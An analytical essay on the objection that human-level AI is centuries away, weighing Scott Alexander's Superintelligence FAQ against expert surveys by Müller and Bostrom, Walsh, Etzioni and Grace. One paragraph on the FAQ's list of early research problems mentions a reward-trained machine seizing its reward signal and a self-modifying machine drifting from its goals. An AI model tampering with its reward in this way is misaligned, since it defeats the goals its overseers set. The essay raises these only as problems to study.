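# "Human-level AI is centuries away": the objection and the Superintelligence FAQ's reply

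## The objection and what the FAQ answers

Human-level AI can do roughly what people can do across most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every field. In the mid-2010s, scientists, businesspeople and journalists argued publicly over whether superintelligence might endanger humanity and whether researchers should prepare for it. A common objection to worrying now was that human-level AI was centuries away.

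Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, took up that reply in his *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers. He posted it on 20 September 2016 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and, increasingly, AI. The FAQ is loosely adapted from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The FAQ's second question is "AIs aren't as smart as rats, let alone humans ..."

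Alexander answers "Maybe", and concedes that no AI of 2016 could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. His only evidence about dates is one sentence on a survey of leading AI scientists: "on average they expect human-level AI as early as 2040", with AI above the human level "following shortly after". The rest of his case doesn't depend on a date. He argues that the warning may be short however distant the event, and that early research costs little. Near the end of the *Superintelligence FAQ*, he puts superintelligence anywhere from decades "to centuries away". He tries to show only that it is unsafe to count on having centuries, not that the objector is wrong about the timing.

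Alexander does not name the survey in that sentence, but he almost certainly meant the one in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Its respondents gave 2040 as the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI (half gave an earlier year and half a later one). A year before the FAQ, in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), Alexander had cited the same survey by name and more carefully, giving a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The FAQ's "expect" leaves out the probability. "Shortly after" is also loose, since the median respondent gave superintelligence only a 10% chance of following within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

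"Human-level" is also too vague for surveys, so most use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that can do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, set a much higher bar in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Dates forecast under one definition therefore don't apply to the other.

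### A judgement and a calculation

The objection comes in two forms, which call for different answers. One is the plain judgement that human-level AI is far off. Its best-known version comes from Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who compared worrying about superintelligence to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". (Alexander places Ng at Facebook, but he was then at the Chinese search company Baidu.) Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, called the matter "so far out that we can write science fiction about it".

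Ng and LeCun built these systems and knew how far they fell short, so their judgement deserves some weight. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Alexander agreed with the sceptics that AI was nowhere near human intelligence and that no obvious path led there. But the lack of an obvious path is about as consistent with a wait of thirty years as with one of three hundred.

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, proposed in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) to ask about past progress instead of the future. His question was how far a subfield of AI had come in the last twenty years, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human ability. For his own area, the use of probability in AI, he guessed 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. He concluded that at current rates there was probably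 at least a century to go, "and maybe a great many centuries".

At 5% progress every twenty years, reaching human-level AI would take 400 years, of which 380 remain after the first twenty. At 10%, 180 years remain. The estimate of two to four centuries comes from these two figures.

The 380-year estimate assumes a constant pace. If the pace instead doubles every twenty years, the three twenty-year periods after the first 5% add 10%, 20% and 40%, bringing the total to 75% after sixty more years. The following period would add 80%, so the remaining 25% takes about six years. The same reported progress so far then implies a wait of about 66 years instead of 380.

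Hanson kept asking experts he met until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page the group kept updating, lists the answers. Melanie Mitchell put analogical reasoning at 5%, Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20%, and Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training at about 1%. Boi Faltings thought that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) had passed human level twenty years before. Four people, all answering in 2014 or later, saw progress speeding up, and three of them dated the change to the last few years. Two others, answering in 2014 and 2015, saw a slowdown, so the answers are mixed but hardly suggest steady progress.

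In 2016 the AI Impacts survey put a version of Hanson's question to machine learning researchers. It covered however long each person had worked in a subfield, not a fixed twenty years, and it also asked whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extends both sets of answers in a straight line, counting from 2020:

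| Respondents | Answers | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal sample | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |

So the same method gives estimates from a generation to nearly four centuries, depending on who is asked. Experience explains part of the gap. AI Impacts suggests that either veterans average the recent fast progress over earlier slow decades, or newcomers overrate what they have just seen. The first explanation looks likelier because 67% of the 2016 respondents reported acceleration, though eight veterans are too few to settle it. Hanson had asked people to judge each field as it stood twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick out the areas that happened to do well. That is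 a sensible precaution against that bias, but it doesn't justify assuming a constant pace, which many of the people asked did not believe in.

### What the survey reply needs

Alexander's sentence about the survey is an argument with its steps left out. Written in full, it has three premises:

1. AI experts, when asked, gave dates within decades and not centuries.
2. The people who answered represent the field.
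3. Experts' dates are evidence about when human-level AI will really arrive.

Readers easily confuse two conclusions that might follow. The weak one is that nobody can be confident that human-level AI is centuries away, and the strong one is that it is likely by the middle of the century.

The strong conclusion requires all three premises to hold almost fully. If the respondents were disproportionately people who take human-level AI seriously, or if experts can't predict when AI will reach human level, the 2040 date is weak evidence. Alexander acknowledged the first problem in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, warning that such people may be more likely to answer a survey about human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom raised the second, noting that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made.

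The weak conclusion holds even if the second and third premises are considerably weaker. A reader might give Hanson's estimate of centuries four times the weight of the survey, leaving a one-in-five chance that the survey is the better guide. Since the survey gives even odds of human-level AI by 2040, that reader should still put the probability at about 10%, which is too high to ignore for something that might be catastrophic. To make it low enough to ignore, the objector must give the survey almost no weight and also have a better reason for confidence. Ng's remark doesn't provide one, and Hanson's calculation does so only if the pace of progress holds.

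If AI forecasts are unreliable, that weakens the objector's case at least as much as Alexander's. Alexander's 2015 essay quotes the computer scientist David McAllester, who recalled John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, saying that when people asked him when human-level AI would come, he answered "between five and five hundred years from now". Someone who accepts so wide a range can reject the strong conclusion, but also has to reject "centuries away".

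The survey reply is weaker against Hanson than it looks, because his evidence is also expert testimony. He would say that researchers know what has happened in their own subfield but not what will happen, so their reports of past progress deserve more trust than their forecasts. That is a fair point about the third premise, but the two methods agreed in the 2016 survey. The direct question gave a median of 2056, and a straight-line extrapolation from past progress gave the same year.

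### Short warning

Alexander next argues that even if human-level AI is far off, there may be little time between "obviously not there yet" and "too late to prepare." He calls the transition from below human ability to far above it a "takeoff." A slow takeoff lasts decades or longer, and he concedes that planning now would then be as silly as Ng suggests. In a moderate takeoff, AI improves unevenly for decades and then goes from below a smart adult to far beyond Einstein in about a year. A fast takeoff takes only days or weeks.

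His evidence for the moderate kind comes from the board game Go. In 1997 the best Go program, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who played under an eleven-stone handicap. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten any professional in a fair game. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion, four games to one.

He also argues from evolution that the popular scale of intelligence exaggerates the gap between an average person and Einstein. Evolution took some fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, only about five million more to reach humans, and no extra time to produce Einstein, who was a random variation on the existing design. On a scale redrawn to match, chimpanzees score 60, the average human 98 and Einstein 100. Machines gaining two points a year would take nineteen years to get from chimpanzee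 to average human and one more to reach Einstein, compared with fifty years for that last step on the popular scale.

Go is limited evidence about general intelligence because it is one game with fixed rules and a clear winner. The victory also followed years of visible progress. In a comment on Alexander's 2015 essay, Harald K described following a computer Go mailing list over the previous decade, as statistical methods raised programs from beginner grades to a strong amateur rank. Anyone on that list had years of notice that programs were improving, but could not have learned from it when they would go from strong amateur to world champion. Go therefore supports the claim that the final stage of progress can be fast and, more weakly, the claim that it can come as a surprise.

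Alexander then uses Ng's comparison to argue the opposite. He supposes that Mars can hold 10 billion people, 100 colonists land there, their number doubles every twenty years, and everyone agrees to start worrying when the planet is 75% full. He calculates that they would start worrying after 458 years and the planet would be full after 464. Those figures are too low. Growth from 100 people to 7.5 billion takes 20 × log₂(75,000,000) years, or about 523, and growth to 10 billion takes about 532. The correct gap is a little over eight years instead of six, which doesn't change his point.

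That window is 20 × log₂(4/3) years long however many centuries come before it. Under exponential growth, then, you can't infer from how far away a problem is how much notice you will get. The same colony also shows how Hanson's method can go wrong. When Mars is 5% full, the last twenty years have covered 2.5% of the distance. A colonist who extrapolates from that rate will conclude that the limit is 760 years off, when it is actually 86 years off.

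Still, the Martians had a census, and anyone who plotted it could have predicted the year of the crisis centuries ahead. Their mistake was a foolish rule about when to act. There is no agreed measure of AI progress, which makes a fixed threshold for action more dangerous but also leaves open whether progress follows such a curve. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he expects AI to arrive too gradually to take people by surprise, with concrete signs of trouble visible before it is too late. If he is right, the short-warning argument fails regardless of when AI arrives.

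### Cheap insurance

Alexander's last reply is that early research costs little. If superintelligence is centuries away and the research turns out to be premature, he writes, "little will have been lost"; if superintelligence is imminent, the research is vital. He describes the whole field in 2016 as a few dozen researchers and a few million dollars. Early work is worth paying for when the chance that AI comes soon, multiplied by the good the work would then do, exceeds its cost, so at a cost this low, a small chance is enough to justify it.

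Some of the sceptics accepted this. LeCun said that even if the risk were very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research thought that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some time and effort. Alexander concluded in 2015 that the two camps disagreed mostly about when to start preparing, and much less about when human-level AI would come.

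The weak spot is the assumption that early work helps. Hanson argues in the AI Impacts conversation that people usually need a concrete design in front of them to anticipate problems usefully, and can seldom do it from an abstract description. He also thinks AI is still too distant for building up a research field to help. If nobody can know what the eventual systems will look like, safety work done now may not apply to them, in which case even a small amount of it would be wasted.

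Alexander had already addressed this in a 2015 essay, the subject of the LessWrong thread *SSC Discussion: No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*. The first three steps of the essay's five-step argument go from human-level AI to AI far above human level to a world in which human survival depends on the AI's goals. Alexander spends the essay on the last two steps, which are that useful research on those goals is possible now and that it would be unwise to wait for a clear and present need.

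The *Superintelligence FAQ* lists problems that philosophers can start on before anyone has a design for a human-level AI. One is how a machine that rewrites its own code could be sure of keeping its goals. Another is how to train a machine by reward without teaching it to seize the reward signal, the way a person might take heroin instead of doing anything pleasant. A third is how a machine could learn what people value, as distinct from what they command. These problems are closer to philosophy than to engineering, and none is stated in terms of a particular design.

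These warnings do make assumptions about design, though. A later commenter under the FAQ pointed out that they assume reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, is the only way to make intelligence. Developers later built systems that learn language first. The commenter added that these systems also use reinforcement learning, and that the worries carry over to that part. So Hanson's objection removes only some of the early work's value.

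Early research is most likely to be out of date if human-level AI is centuries away, but in that case Alexander already counts the money as lost. If AI comes soon, its designs will have had less time to diverge from what researchers can study today. His claim that "little will have been lost" is true of a few million dollars, but anyone who wants to spend far more, or to slow AI research down, still has to argue about when human-level AI will arrive.

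Alexander also tested how much essays like his change readers' minds. For *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), about three thousand of his blog readers each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, including a draft of the FAQ, and the fifth was an unrelated placebo. Readers rated several claims from 1 to 10. The average rating for the likelihood of human-level AI before 2100 rose from 5.7 before reading to 5.9 after. Overall concern about AI risk rose more, by half a point. The four AI essays did not differ significantly in their effects. Most participants already knew the debate fairly well, so the results may not apply to newcomers.

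## The survey behind the reply: Müller and Bostrom

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both philosophers at Oxford, ran their survey online from November 2012 to the spring of 2013. Some people already feared superintelligence within decades while others dismissed it as science fiction, and the two wanted to know how expert opinion was really distributed. They published a short version in 2014 and the full paper in 2016. Müller and Bostrom invited four groups:

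- PT-AI: the 88 participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. Most were theorists, and many were critical of large claims for AI.
- AGI: the 111 participants in two linked conferences on artificial general intelligence, held at Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom organised one and hosted the other. Most of these people did technical work, and they believed that the field should aim directly at general intelligence.
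- EETN: the roughly 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100: the hundred living AI authors with the most citations on Microsoft Academic Search, mostly senior technical researchers.

In total, 170 of 549 people replied (31%). Anyone in two groups answered once but was counted in both, so the number of individuals may be slightly lower.

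Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" because they thought it vague and likely to put people off. They asked instead about HLMI, but its definition in terms of "most human professions" was also imprecise. They later wished they had specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of respondents' remarks, one person wondered whether machines built for single professions counted. If so, the target might already have been met, depending on how finely one divides the professions.

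The questionnaire opened with a list of research approaches that might lead to HLMI, to make people think about what it would take before they named a date. Respondents then gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". The spread between the three years shows how sure a respondent is of the date. Someone who answers 2022, 2040 and 2075 is much less certain than someone who answers 2038, 2040 and 2042, though both have the same 50% year.

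| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median 10% year | Median 50% year | Median 90% year | Mean 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| EETN | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| TOP100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

### Median, mean and "never"

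The overall mean is four decades later than the median because a few very late answers can raise the mean without moving the median. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2300, the median is 2040, but the mean is 2091, later than four of the five answers. If the last person says 3000 instead, the mean rises to 2231 and the median stays at 2040. No answer could be early enough to offset such late ones, since nobody could name a year before 2012.

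The answers must have included some very late years. The variance of a set of answers (the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely they scatter) can't exceed the distance from the lowest possible answer to the mean, times the distance from the mean to the highest answer. Here the lowest possible answer is 2012, the mean is 2081, which is 69 years later, and the standard deviation is 153 years. So 153² ≤ 69 × (latest answer − 2081), which puts the latest answer at about 2420 or later. The same calculation for the TOP100 group gives about 2270, so at least one of the most-cited authors thought even odds of HLMI were centuries away. The tables don't show how many people put their 50% year after 2100, but it was fewer than half, since the median was 2040.

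Two respondents (1.2%) ticked "never" at the 10% mark, seven (4.1%) at the 50% mark and 28 (16.5%) at the 90% mark. "Never" at the 90% mark means only that, however distant the year, the respondent sees more than a 10% chance that HLMI won't exist by then.

Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the median at the 50% mark, because adding seven late answers to 170 moves the middle by only three or four places. The effect is larger at the 90% mark, where restoring the 28 omitted answers puts the median about 60% of the way through the named years, ordered from earliest to latest. The true median is therefore somewhat later than 2075.

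The number of outright sceptics may also have been higher than seven. On the opening question, 17.8% of respondents, about thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Most of them must then have named a year for a 50% chance or left that question blank. Tom Ziemke, a respondent, complained in the comments on the PT-AI site that the list had no option for "I doubt that the aim will ever be achieved". Some doubters may have ticked "No method" because it was the closest option.

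### The FAQ's sentence against the numbers

The *Superintelligence FAQ* attributes the year 2040 to "leading AI scientists", but only the TOP100 group fits that description, and its median was 2050. "On average" is true of the median, but readers would ordinarily take it to refer to the mean, which was 2081.

"Shortly after" fits the most-cited authors' answers even less well than the whole sample's. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 50% chance within thirty, compared with 10% and 75% for the whole sample and 15% and 90% for the AGI group. It would have been accurate to write that the most-cited AI researchers who replied typically gave even odds of HLMI by 2050, and even odds that superintelligence would follow within thirty years.

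That is less striking than what Alexander wrote, but it doesn't undermine his first premise. In all four groups, including the one with the most critics of AI, the median year given for a 50% chance of human-level AI was within four decades of the survey.

### Does the sample represent the field?

Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, so they knew who was asking. This included 72 from the AGI group. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh objected that these researchers might be predisposed to expect HLMI early, and that most AI research aims at specific tasks rather than HLMI. Alexander came to agree, writing on Slate Star Codex in 2017 that the survey had oversampled "experts at weird futurist conferences".

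We can estimate the size of this distortion from the table. The median of a combined group always lies between the lowest and highest medians of its parts, so the 98 replies from outside the AGI group must have a median between 2048 and 2050. Including the AGI group brought the headline date forward by eight to ten years. This is an error in the FAQ's figure, but a small one compared with a claim about centuries.

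We know less about what the people who didn't reply thought. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. The invitation probably discouraged others who shared his opinion, because it said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, though it also urged people to answer even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided".

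Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this bias. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by email to answer, which three did. The one from PT-AI gave a 50% year later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. The two from TOP100 gave years that average 2025, which is 25 years earlier than their group's median.

Müller and Bostrom found no support here for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, though they conceded that the sample was far too small for confidence. Even a larger sample of the same kind would probably miss people who, like Dreyfus, object to the question, because they are unlikely to give in to a second request. Here, 25 of the 28 did not reply.

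Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the surveys available by 2016 and found that most had at least one of three faults. Their respondents were mostly not AI scientists, were mainly HLMI enthusiasts, or had not been chosen by any objective criterion. Only the TOP100 group had none of these faults, but 71 of its hundred members didn't answer. At least half of those who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI said 2050 or earlier. The survey doesn't rule out a median after 2100 for the full hundred, though that would require at least roughly half of the 71 to put their own 50% year after 2100.

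Walsh ran a better test in January and February 2017 by putting the same question to other researchers. He surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics researchers, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI researchers and 2065 among the roboticists. For comparison, he also asked readers of a news article about AI on The Conversation, whose median was 2039. The FAQ's date was closer to these lay readers' median than to that of either group of specialists.

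Walsh's respondents had just judged which of 70 occupations machines might take over within two decades, which could have changed how they thought about HLMI. He also offered a short list of dates ending in 2100, "after 2100" and "never", whereas Müller and Bostrom had let people choose any year. The list matters most for his 90% years, 2109 and 2118, because they depend on how he treated the answer "after 2100". His 50% years are easier to trust because they lie within the range on offer. Judging by those, the mainstream of the field seems to have expected HLMI some twenty years later than the FAQ implied, but still well within the century. Grace and colleagues later surveyed even broader samples.

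Specialists aren't necessarily neutral either. Sam Freed, who worked on human-like AI at Sussex, said in the survey's comments that he would not be in the field if he weren't strongly optimistic about it. People rarely build a career on a problem they think is hopeless, so even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers may lean towards early dates.

Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. They still argued that the effects of superintelligence deserved research, since experts thought it likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity. They also offered a version of the argument that doesn't depend on dates. They knew of no compelling reason why progress in AI should stop, or why superintelligent systems should be good for people.

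### The rival polls

A sceptic could point to other polls. The best known of the earlier ones was taken at AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in July 2006 to mark fifty years since the summer project there that launched the field. The organisers asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41%) said more than fifty years, another 50 said never, and only 23 said within fifty years. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results and printed some of them in their paper.

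This looks like a very different field from the one Müller and Bostrom surveyed six years later, but the question was also different. Matching "every other aspect of human intelligence" is much harder than being able to do most professions, and AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* notes that some voters may have taken the phrase to include consciousness. Many of the voters were also probably students.

Another vote on the same day shows how much the wording mattered. Participants were asked when people would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Almost half (44 of 89) said within fifty years or already, and only 21% said never. Fewer people voted, and understanding how to build something isn't the same as having built it, but the drop from 41% to 21% makes it hard to read the first result as a settled belief that human-level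 AI was impossible. Those who answered "more than 50 years" also committed themselves only to a date after 2056, which is later than Müller and Bostrom's median but need not be centuries away.

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, set out to refute Bostrom's figures. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 193 of its fellows, on his behalf, when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". AAAI chooses its fellows for significant and sustained contributions. The poll used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

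Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, the day Alexander posted the FAQ, in an article titled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He combined the last two groups and concluded that for 92.5% of the fellows, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". One fellow had written, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

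He also attacked the data in Bostrom's book, saying that the book gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions and that the data relied on respondents from Greece. The paper gives both the rates and the wording. The median was 2050 for the Greek association and 2048 for the Thessaloniki conference, so including these groups made the overall date later, which works against his argument. His objection would have been stronger against the Oxford conferences, whose respondents gave earlier dates.

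The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine later that year. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that the two surveys agreed. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had said that merely human-level AI would not reach a 50% chance for more than 25 years, so anyone who knew those results would have predicted that most fellows would choose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. Russell had chosen that answer himself. Bostrom had in effect chosen it too, since he wrote in his book that the survey medians put too little probability on late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

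The dates support Dafoe and Russell's argument. Twenty-five years from the poll is 2041. Someone who held exactly the overall median views in Müller and Bostrom's survey would give HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 and superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years, so that person would also have had to tick "more than 25 years". Etzioni answered Dafoe and Russell in November 2016 but did not address this argument, saying only that they differed on many of the details.

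The 25% who said "never" are harder to reconcile with Müller and Bostrom's survey, where only 4.1% gave that answer at the 50% mark. Part of the gap must come from the question, since Etzioni asked about superintelligence, a much higher bar than HLMI, and did not ask about probabilities. Walsh suggests that the two sets of answers look similar if Etzioni's question is treated as asking when superintelligence would be 90% likely, and 16.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents did say "never" at that mark. But the fellows were eminent, and 41% of them replied, compared with 29% of the TOP100. Their answers are a reason to suspect that Müller and Bostrom heard from too few firm sceptics.

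The poll gives much less support to the claim that human-level AI is centuries away. Its most popular option covers any date from 2041 onward, so both Russell, who was urging people to prepare, and the fellow who wrote "Centuries most likely" would have chosen it.

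## What later surveys found

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. She surveyed larger groups than Müller and Bostrom did and used almost identical questions each time.

Some respondents get a question about HLMI in AI Impacts' strict sense, in which machines beat human workers at every task. Others get a question about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups have to judge what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), give the dates for the first three surveys:

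| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 22% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and report the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. These years are therefore neither medians nor means of the years people named. Someone who thinks HLMI is three hundred years away and someone who thinks it is ten thousand years away both contribute a probability of zero to the average for 2047, so very late answers can't make the date much later, as they did with Müller and Bostrom's mean.

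The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues held similar opinions, so the change of sample doesn't explain the jump. Forecasts for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, came forward by only one year on average. Respondents seem to have changed their general impression of AI far more than their expectations of what it would do next, which is a reason not to treat the general dates as very precise.

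AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 respondents. Its report is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, which suggests that the predicted dates moved earlier again.

Researchers also changed their minds about whether it was too early to start work. Grace showed them an argument by Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI might pursue goals that differ from people's, and asked how valuable it was to work on this problem now, compared with other problems in AI. In 2016, 63% called it less valuable and about 8% called it more valuable, according to Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex. In 2023, 30% called it less valuable and 31% called it more valuable, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

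### Comparing 2040 with 2047

Grace's date of 2047 is later than the 2040 that Alexander quoted, but her milestone is also stricter than Bostrom's, as Alexander pointed out on Slate Star Codex in 2017. A consistent respondent would expect Bostrom's milestone no later than Grace's, and probably earlier.

The form of the question also affects the answers. Müller and Bostrom named a probability and asked for a year. Grace does this with half of her respondents. She gives the other half a number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40, and asks how likely machines are to have reached the milestone by then. This second form produces later dates every time. In 2023, the estimated time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years with this form and 17 years with the one Müller and Bostrom used.

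A fairer comparison takes the median answer of only the people who got the question in Müller and Bostrom's form. The raw figures are in Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2043, 20 years after the survey. Walsh's survey had suggested that the FAQ's date was about twenty years earlier than the mainstream of the field expected in 2017. By 2023 the mainstream gave a date close to the FAQ's, for a stricter milestone.

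The 2023 survey supports the FAQ's "shortly after" no more than the earlier survey did. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would follow within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

### Every task and every occupation

The sceptic's best evidence is in the last column of the table. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they should also be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet respondents put FAOL 75 years later than HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. Respondents were assigned one of the two questions at random (in 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL), so the gap can't come from differences between the two groups. Someone who read only the HLMI answers would think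 the FAQ was roughly right, but someone who read only the FAOL answers would conclude that AI researchers think human-level AI is about a century away.

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording alone changed the answers. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions make them. Grace and colleagues also mention that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that only the FAOL question follows a series of questions about particular jobs.

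The assumption about science can't explain much of the gap. Among people given a number of years, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, and the median chance of FAOL within 50 years was only 10%. Suppose both groups held the same view of AI, and the FAOL group answered lower only because it allowed for wars and other disasters. To get from 50% to 10%, its members would have to think a disaster had at least an 80% chance of stopping progress, which few people who plan a career in research can believe.

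The series of job questions is a more plausible cause. Before respondents reach FAOL, they estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated. They then think of a job they expect to be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too. After that, they can't sensibly give an earlier date for all jobs together. The HLMI group isn't asked these questions and may answer with easier tasks in mind.

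This doesn't settle which group gave the better answer. Thinking about a hard case may correct a careless guess. Alexander suggested something similar about the 2016 survey, in which researchers ranked their own job as the hardest of those listed. He wondered whether they did so because they knew its difficulties in detail but had only a vague picture of a bestselling novelist's work.

But the FAOL dates imply an oddly long gap between automating AI research and automating all jobs. In 2016 respondents expected machines to take over AI research in about 80 years and all jobs in about 125. Alexander asked what other job could take forty years longer than AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, raised the same objection to the 2023 dates, which imply that machines will do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two human generations before they can do every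 other job. Machines that good at research would presumably speed up the automation of the remaining jobs. The FAOL dates make sense only if they would not, or if some jobs are extraordinarily hard to automate for reasons that research can't remove.

Grace's version of Hanson's question gives a third estimate. If progress continued at the rate respondents reported in 2023, the median respondent's own area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24-year estimate for HLMI than to the 93-year estimate for FAOL. But it only mildly supports the earlier date, because human-level AI requires every area to reach human level, including the slowest.

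Alexander drew a more cautious lesson from the 2016 survey than he had from Müller and Bostrom's. He wrote that the framing effect made it "hard to argue AI experts actually have a strong opinion on this". Individual answers differed just as widely. Several experts were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. He concluded that researchers are very unsure, and that people who rule out human-level AI before 2050 should be less confident. (He also disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend at the time.)

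Most coverage of the surveys gives only the earlier dates, those for HLMI. Adamczewski found that other writers had reported the HLMI figures far more often than the FAOL ones. Grace (2022) had warned about this when she announced the 2022 results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, describing her own headline figure as "biasedly not including" the FAOL answers.

Adamczewski's remedy was to combine the two questions into a single estimate. He drew a curve exactly through each person's three points and took the median of the curves instead of their average. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had only moderate confidence that merging the questions was an improvement, and very low confidence in choosing the median. If the job questions distort the FAOL answers, they also distort the combined estimate.

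Adamczewski's figures for the spread of opinion are more useful than the combined date. A quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. On the FAOL question, the answers for around 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. Because the field is so split, the combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2073 may match almost no one's actual view. He advises against reporting a single year.

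### Who answered

In 2023, 85% of the researchers Grace contacted did not take part, so Alexander's worry that enthusiasts are more likely to answer applies here too.

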